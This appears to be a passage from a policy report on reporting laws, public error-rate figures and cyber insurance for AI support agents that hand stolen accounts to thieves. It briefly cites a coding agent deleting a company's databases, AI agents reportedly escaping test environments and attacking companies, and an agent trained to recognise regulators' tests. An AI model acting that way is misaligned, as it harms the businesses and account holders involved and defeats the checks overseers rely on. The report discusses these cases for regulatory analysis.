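Several newer rules require companies to report security or AI incidents, but few of them fit a stolen customer account.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a rule in July 2023 that requires listed companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a company must describe it publicly within four business days of deciding that it is. A shutdown as costly as Clorox's would qualify, but the Instagram takeovers probably would not. At the earlier guess of $1,000 per victim, the total harm equals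 about 0.01 percent of Meta's yearly revenue, and Meta bore only part of it. The rule therefore misses incidents in which the company has shifted most of the cost to other people.

A 2022 law on critical infrastructure requires companies in sectors such as banking and telecoms to report substantial incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours. The requirement begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and the agency had postponed that rule to May 2026. A bank whose support agent gave attackers access to thousands of accounts might have to report it, but the reports are confidential, so they would not inform customers.

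The EU's NIS2 Directive on network security covers social networks and requires them to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's reporting duty, so that companies would report a breach to the data protection regulator only if it puts people at high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. It also proposed a single website for reports under several laws, so that companies would not have to describe the same incident repeatedly.

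Kesari's findings support only part of that plan. His evidence against disclosing low-risk breaches comes from American laws that require companies to notify customers, whereas the GDPR already requires customer notices only for high-risk breaches. The plan would mainly reduce reporting to regulators, which was one of the two most effective provisions in his study. Porcedda had already warned that EU reporting rules might not be showing authorities and the public how well companies protect data.

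Laws on AI incidents mainly address much larger harms than account takeovers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents. These mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but customer support isn't on its list of high-risk uses.

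| Rule | Who gets the report | Would it cover takeovers through a support agent? |
|---|---|---|
| State breach laws | Victims, often a regulator | Depends on the state and the data exposed |
| GDPR | Regulator, and victims if the risk is high | Yes, if it protects the account holders |
| SEC rule | The public | Only if the losses matter to investors |
| US critical infrastructure law | CISA, in confidence | Possibly, at a bank or phone company |
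| EU AI Act | Regulators | Generally no |
| California and New York AI laws | State officials | No, unless the harm was catastrophic |

An AI support agent could therefore give attackers access to thousands of accounts without any AI law requiring a report. Breach laws might require one, but their requirements concern the stolen data rather than the procedure that failed.

### Figures worth publishing

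A large deployer could publish a few figures about account recovery every three months, whether or not it had suffered a breach:

- Wrongful resets per million completed recoveries
- Owners wrongly refused per million requests
- The typical time to restore a stolen account, and the time for the slowest tenth
- Days between the first wrongful reset in an attack and its discovery
- The share of thefts that the company found before a customer or journalist did

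The first two figures need to appear together. In the earlier example of a million recovery requests, the lenient check produces about 2,060 wrongful resets per million completed recoveries and the strict check about 220. Anyone who saw only those rates would prefer the strict check without knowing that it locks out 79,200 more owners.

Users are unlikely to act on such figures. The Home Depot study found no sign of customers leaving, and in Britain publishing banks' fraud and refund figures had no clear effect on which bank people chose. Disclosure can work when it is simple and people have alternatives. Romanosky and colleagues cite a study of restaurants that had to disclose their hygiene ratings, which found that customers favored the cleaner ones, inspection scores rose, and fewer people got food poisoning. Switching is harder for users of a social network, because a photographer with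 50,000 followers, for example, can't move them to another one.

Companies that buy support agents have more choice. A bank comparing two suppliers could ask for both error rates and write them into the contract. A florist couldn't negotiate such a clause but could still pick the safer product.

Romanosky and colleagues cite research in which share prices fell by 0.6 percent on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, but the fall was short-lived. Pollution reporting offers a more hopeful precedent. When American companies first had to publish their toxic emissions, those whose shares fell most later cut their emissions the most. Account takeovers would have to be common or expensive for investors in a company as large as Meta to react similarly.

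The figures could be most useful to regulators. If two social networks reported 2,060 and 220 wrongful resets per million, an attorney general would know which one to question. A rising rate would also be a reason to ask for records before the next attack. Without comparable numbers, the 41 attorneys general who wrote to Meta in 2024 had to rely on complaints, which don't show how often account recovery failed.

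Someone would have to set common definitions. Vaaler and Greenwood propose a federal expert body that would set technical standards and publish data in a form consumers can use. Vaaler thinks Congress is unlikely to act and suggests that state attorneys general start with better archives.

Small deployers would need different treatment. A booking website that handles 500 recoveries a year and makes one mistake has an error rate of 2,000 per million, which is almost no evidence of its quality. Its supplier could instead combine the results from all the supplier's customers.

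### Notice fatigue, attackers and undetected thefts

People who receive too many warnings may stop reading them. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 percent of the 163,000 people offered free credit monitoring accepted it, according to Romanosky and colleagues. This risk is a good argument against sending more letters about old incidents, but not against sending quarterly figures to a regulator or alerting account owners to a reset while they can still stop it.

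Another objection is that disclosure could help thieves, because error rates show which company is the easiest target, even though they don't reveal how an attack works. A regulator could hold back a figure for a few months while the company fixed a known flaw. The SEC's rule already lets companies omit technical details that would interfere with their response. But secrecy has limited value once thieves are sharing a method, and the Instagram instructions were on Telegram before Meta turned off its tool.

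Undetected thefts are a harder problem, because a company that monitors its accounts poorly will find fewer thefts and so report fewer. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, model a regulator that audits companies and fines those with unreported breaches. The regulator can't tell from an audit whether a company hid a breach or never noticed it. Suppose that reporting a breach costs a company $1 million and that an audit has a 5 percent chance of finding an unreported one. The fine must exceed $20 million to make reporting worthwhile, but it would also apply to an honest company whose monitoring had failed. Laube and Böhme conclude that it may be difficult to set penalties that leave society better off.

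The threat of fines can also distort spending. In a second model, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) finds that companies subject to mandatory reporting spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, though the way regulators enforce the rules may shift spending toward prevention. Some extra spending on detection might be welcome for account recovery, given that Meta took six weeks to notice the thefts.

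With independent testing, a regulator wouldn't have to rely on the company's own count. It could hire some people to open accounts and others to pose as the owners and try to recover them, much as the Princeton researchers did with phone carriers. In the earlier example, the lenient check lets in 20 percent of thieves and the strict one 2 percent. In a hundred attempts at each, about 20 would get past the lenient check and 2 past the strict one, enough to tell the two apart. At an hour per attempt and $20 an hour, testing each check would cost about $2,000 in wages. The testers would have to keep trying new methods, because a company could otherwise train its agent to recognize the test and leave other weaknesses in place.

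## Cyber insurance, AI exclusions and compulsory cover

Like a regulator, an insurer that covers a deployer's losses has a reason to test account recovery and find out how often the support agent lets thieves in. Insurance might therefore make deployers more careful without detailed safety rules, and some people have proposed making it compulsory for AI.

### What a safeguard saves an insured deployer

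An insurer asks about a deployer's safeguards before it sells a policy, and it can encourage them by charging less to companies that have them. It can also write required controls into the contract, so that a company that drops them may lose its cover. After a breach, it can supply lawyers and investigators to limit the damage.

Suppose a deployer has a 2 percent yearly chance of a $5 million loss. The insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year, so that is the base premium before its costs and profit. A safeguard that halves the chance of a loss saves the insurer an average of $50,000 a year. But the insurer will lower the premium to reflect this only if it can verify that the safeguard exists and works.

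| Deployer's insurance | What the safeguard saves the deployer each year |
|---|---|
| None | $50,000 |
| Full cover, safeguard verified | $50,000 |
| Cover above the first $500,000, safeguard not verified | $5,000 |
| Full cover, safeguard not verified | $0 |

The last two rows show moral hazard. Even with perfect verification, insurance only restores the incentive the deployer would have had without it. Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, add that a rational company would already have any control that pays for itself. They also note that a control usually saves the company more than it saves the insurer, because the policy covers only some of the losses. So insurance helps most when a company misjudges its own risk or couldn't pay for the loss.

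The $5 million includes only what the deployer would have to pay. If account holders would lose another $20 million, the premium doesn't reflect that loss.

Insurers can also reduce or refuse payment after a loss if the customer gave wrong answers. Coalition (2026), which sells cyber policies on behalf of larger insurers, uses a formula from British law in its policy for the town council of Barton-upon-Humber in England. If a customer unintentionally gave wrong information and the insurer charged too little as a result, the insurer can reduce its payment in the same proportion. In the example, a deployer that paid a premium of $50,000 instead of $100,000 would get only half of its $5 million. If the customer misled the insurer deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can pay nothing and keep the premium.

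This rule discourages lying, but it can't reveal a flaw nobody knows about. A deployer that believes its code compares email addresses will say so, and the insurer may not learn otherwise until thieves find the flaw. A test would be more useful, and the hundred-attempt test described earlier would cost only 2 percent of a $100,000 premium. But the town council paid £177, before tax, for £250,000 of cover, and no insurer can afford to test a customer's systems at that price.

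### How cyber insurers have priced security

*Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, a RAND study by Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, examined how American insurers price cyber risk, using 235 documents filed with state regulators. It raised concerns that insurance could backfire through moral hazard and that insurers might be unable to tell safe clients from risky ones. According to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2017) in *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies*, many insurers charged a flat rate based on expected losses, while more sophisticated ones used answers to security questionnaires. Woods and Moore report that 45 percent of the pricing formulas ignored security and that the application forms asked very little about technical systems.

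Woods and Moore also interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market, who decide which risks to accept and at what price. Large clients often answered questions by phone instead of filling in the forms, and some questions went unanswered. One underwriter suggested that a company could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on, so an insurer might not know that hundreds of its clients used the same support agent. The underwriters gave discounts for good security overall but couldn't say what any single control was worth.

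Competition helps explain these weak checks. Brokers steer clients toward insurers that ask the fewest questions, and they usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain little by negotiating a cheaper policy with stricter conditions. Most security controls also cost far more than the premium discount they earn. Policies rarely required basic precautions, and when an insurer first refused a claim because the client had left systems unpatched, the common view was that the client should have negotiated those terms away.

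Help after an incident worked better, and all nine underwriters said it reduced losses. In a separate study of claims, legal fees were among the most common costs. Woods and Moore question whether so much of the money should go to professionals rather than to victims, who are often customers with little control over their data.

Most of this evidence predates the worst years of ransomware. Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that ransomware ended a period when the market rewarded insurers for low standards, and made room for those that could price risk accurately and push clients toward better security. Many insurers began to require 2FA for employees. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, because the company had overstated its use of 2FA, and the two sides agreed to cancel it.

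This discipline is firmer than what Woods and Moore found, but it protects employees' logins rather than customers' accounts. An insurer pays for lost income when ransomware stops a client's business, but it may owe very little when thieves take over customers' accounts, so it has less reason to ask how customers reset their passwords. The usual controls may not help much either. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, says standard cyber controls didn't help in 92 percent of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the claim, but it fits the Instagram case, where 2FA for Meta's employees would not have supplied the missing email comparison.

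### AI exclusions in 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they could cover losses from it by default. Insurers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it to the situation twenty years ago, when insurers ended up paying for hacking under ordinary property and liability policies. They responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies.

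The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts standard wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, applies to general liability policies, which most businesses buy in case they injure someone or damage property. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. CG 40 48 removes cover only for this last category, and CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

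Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) defines generative AI as a trained system with "the ability to create content or responses", a definition that covers AI support agents.

It is unclear how many insurers use these forms. The co-founder of Testudo, a startup that insures AI risks, predicted that 95 percent would adopt them immediately, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Testudo would gain customers if that happened. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Verisk executive who had helped write the forms didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. The broker Gallagher says only that CG 40 47 is "beginning to appear" on policies (*What construction companies should know*).

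Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. Berkley's exclusion, for professional liability policies and policies that protect a company's directors, applies to any use or development of AI, and even to a client's failure to recognize AI content made by someone else. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another that excludes claims "in any way involving" the client's alleged use of generative AI. Under that wording, an insurer could refuse a claim even if the AI worked perfectly and ordinary code failed.

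Cyber insurers have mostly chosen to cover AI-related losses rather than exclude them. Coalition (2024) extended its definition of a security failure to include failures caused by AI. But Salangsang (2026) warns in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* that a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Policy wording may also change again. *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (Reuters, 2026) reports that insurers including Beazley, QBE and MSIG were reviewing their cyber policies in August 2026, after AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies.

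### New cover and standards for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with inspection. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls, and outside auditors check whether a company meets them. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the standard covers prompt injection and unauthorized actions by agents, which older certifications leave out. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, has obtained both certification and insurance through AIUC (InsurTech Insights, *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*).

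Linking insurance to audits addresses the verification problem, because an insurer that relies on a careless audit will pay for the mistake. But a certificate for a supplier's agent can't show that the deployer has connected it safely. A bank could buy a certified agent and let it send instructions to a password-reset program that never checks the email address. The audit would have to cover the deployer's account system too, and be repeated whenever that system changed.

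Testudo insures companies that use other firms' AI, including customer service chatbots. Big "I" notes that it promises cover without "invasive, time-consuming audits". Skipping audits makes the policy easier to sell, but it also makes the insurer less able to reward customers for a safeguard, as in the rows of the table where nobody verifies the safeguard.

### Which policy would pay for a takeover

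*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, based on what insurers say publicly. It gives the manipulation of a deployed language model as an example of uncertain cover, because this may or may not count as unauthorized access to a computer system. *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the law firm Fenwick, adds that cover depends more on the legal claim a victim makes than on the technology.

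A general liability policy would rarely help, with or without the new AI exclusion. Stolen money and a lost username don't count as the bodily injury or property damage that these policies cover. A thief who reads someone's messages has invaded their privacy, but the policies usually cover privacy only when the policyholder published the material. If a claim did qualify, Meta could cite its statement that a "separate code path" had failed and argue that the loss didn't arise out of AI. The insurer could answer that the AI tool accepted the thief's request.

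A cyber policy is more promising, though many are written for cases where an intruder broke in. Salangsang describes a coding agent that used valid credentials to delete a software company's databases. That loss might not trigger a policy because nobody had attacked the company. An account takeover does involve an intruder, even if the company's own agent supplied the password. Coalition says it changed its definition of a security failure partly because clients were worried about prompt injection.

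Even if the cause of a loss qualifies for cover, a policy may pay victims nothing. The Barton-upon-Humber policy covers damages the council becomes "legally obligated to pay". It also covers investigations and notices after a breach, whether or not anyone sues. In a case like Instagram's, a similar policy would mainly cover lawyers, investigators and letters to users.

The exclusions narrow the cover further. The policy covers broken promises to keep personal information secure but excludes most other breaches of contract. It also excludes unfair trade practices, except in some proceedings brought by regulators. If an American policy used the same wording, it would probably exclude the claim in *Isgur v. Meta* under California's Unfair Competition Law, and perhaps the claim that Meta broke a promise about deleting content.

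The policy even discourages voluntary compensation, because a client that admits liability or pays a victim without the insurer's consent bears the cost itself. A deployer that wanted to send each victim $100 and an apology would need that consent first, and the insurer has no reason to pay people who can't win in court.

Professional liability insurance, often called errors and omissions cover, pays when a policyholder's mistake in its work for others causes a loss. It suits a supplier that sold a faulty support agent. A retailer or town council that only uses such an agent may not have this cover, and Barton-upon-Humber didn't buy that part of the policy. Broad AI exclusions like Berkley's are spreading fastest in professional and management liability.

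| Policy | Likely result after a takeover | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | No payment | The loss is financial or private |
| Cyber | Pays for investigation and notices; pays victims only if the deployer owes them | Victims have weak legal claims |
| Professional liability | May pay for a supplier's mistake | AI exclusions; many deployers don't have it |
| Victim's home insurance | No payment | Typically excludes digital losses |

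The last row comes from *Insurance vs Digital Harm*, for which Jain, Hrle and Woods read 50 American and British insurance policies, including 26 home policies. Account holders can't count on their own insurance to fill the gap.

### Proposals for compulsory cover

No bill in Congress appears to require companies to insure their AI support agents. The closest proposals concern more dangerous systems or other kinds of risk.

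In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for harm and require them to carry insurance. The European Commission left the insurance requirement out of the AI liability directive it proposed in 2022 and later withdrew. In 2024 the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed compulsory liability insurance for developers of AI with dangerous capabilities, along with stricter liability and punitive damages. Parliament's and Weil's proposals would both strengthen victims' claims and require insurance to pay them.

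A memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, suggested that security would improve cheaply if government contractors bought a basic policy that included advice before an attack and repairs afterward (FDD, 2019). These services don't depend on liability, because the insurer provides them directly to the client. They could help a small business with no security staff, but the policy wouldn't give customers whose accounts were stolen a right to payment.

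The main problem with requiring insurance alone is that it doesn't change who is liable. If the law had required Meta to carry a $100 million policy in 2026, the Instagram victims' claims would have been just as weak. The insurer would have charged a premium based on those weak claims, so the requirement would have given Meta almost no extra reason to test the tool.

Compulsory insurance could do more if the law first required deployers to pay for stolen accounts, for example the $500 per account suggested earlier. Its value would then depend on whether the deployer could afford the bill. Meta could pay $10 million for 20,000 accounts with less than half an hour's revenue, so it would gain little from buying insurance. It could satisfy a simple insurance requirement by setting up a captive, an insurance company that it owns, without any outsider inspecting the support tool. It would be more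 sensible to let large deployers show that they have the money, as many American states do for owners of large vehicle fleets.

The case is stronger for a small deployer. Suppose the booking website from the earlier example has $200,000 in assets and a 2 percent yearly chance of the breach that would cost it $10 million. Without insurance, the owners can lose only the $200,000, so a safeguard that halves the risk is worth $2,000 a year to them. With compulsory cover, the base premium is $200,000 a year, a tenth of the website's revenue, and the same safeguard cuts it by $100,000 if the insurer can verify that the safeguard works.

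The website probably couldn't afford $200,000. But if it limited its agent to the email addresses already on file, and that cut the yearly chance of a breach to 0.05 percent, the base premium would fall to $5,000. Insurers could check this setting cheaply. If they charged everyone a flat rate instead, the website would save nothing by being careful, whereas without insurance it would have saved $2,000. Its customers would still get paid, though.

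### One flaw and a thousand claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 2 percent yearly chance of losing $5 million. It expects about 20 claims a year, so it collects $100 million in base premiums. In most years, it would pay between $55 million and $145 million.

If all 1,000 use the same support agent and a single flaw would affect them all, the average is the same, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and $5 billion, or 50 years of base premiums, once every 50 years on average. Reuters puts the global cyber insurance market at nearly $15 billion in 2025. An executive at the broker Aon has said that insurers can absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. Leung and colleagues call this dependence on a few AI models the only truly new problem for insurers among those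 they studied.

Insurers can protect themselves by excluding events that affect many clients at once, and Salangsang reports that some already do. A compulsory policy with that exclusion would leave victims unpaid after the largest attacks. Without the exclusion, insurers might refuse to sell the policy unless the government promised to cover extreme losses. Woods and Moore advised against such a promise until there was evidence that companies couldn't get enough cyber insurance. Taxpayers might otherwise cover the losses of companies that had neglected basic precautions.

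Shared suppliers also give an insurer more reason to test a product than any single deployer has. A test that halves the chance of the flaw is worth $50,000 a year to each of the 1,000 deployers, too little to justify a thorough inspection, but $50 million a year to an insurer that covers them all. Woods and Moore note that an insurer is well placed to act when one company's security protects others, but none of the underwriters they interviewed mentioned doing so.

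The insurer might also try to recover its payments from the supplier after a breach. Under the Barton-upon-Humber policy, the insurer can take over the client's right to sue, but it accepts any waiver of that right the client signed before the loss. A supplier's liability cap could therefore limit the insurer's claim as well as the deployer's, leaving the supplier owing little to either.

### Lessons from motor insurance

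Most countries require drivers to insure against injuring other people. This works because drivers already owe compensation when they cause a crash, and the policy ensures that there is money to pay it. Insurers also see enough separate crashes to learn which drivers cost more to insure.

British motor insurance law protects victims from disputes between the driver and the insurer. The insurer generally has to pay an injured person even if the driver lied to get the policy, and can then try to recover the money from the driver. If the driver has no insurance, an industry fund pays. Compulsory cover for account takeovers would need similar rules, because under an ordinary policy a deployer's wrong answer on the application form could halve the money available to its customers.

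Motor insurance also shows that moral hazard can be serious. In a 2004 paper, Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia compared American states from 1970 to 1998, when many made insurance compulsory, and estimated that wider coverage had increased traffic deaths. Even insured drivers had their own safety as a reason to be careful. A deployer risks no injury when it gives away someone else's account, so it may respond more strongly to insurance unless the insurer checks its safeguards or leaves it with a substantial share of each loss.

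Drivers' premiums usually rise after a claim, which rewards careful driving. If a deployer's premiums rose after claims for account takeovers, it would also have a reason to undercount stolen accounts, just as it would if it owed a fixed payment for each one. The insurer would therefore need access to the deployer's reset records and the right to test them.
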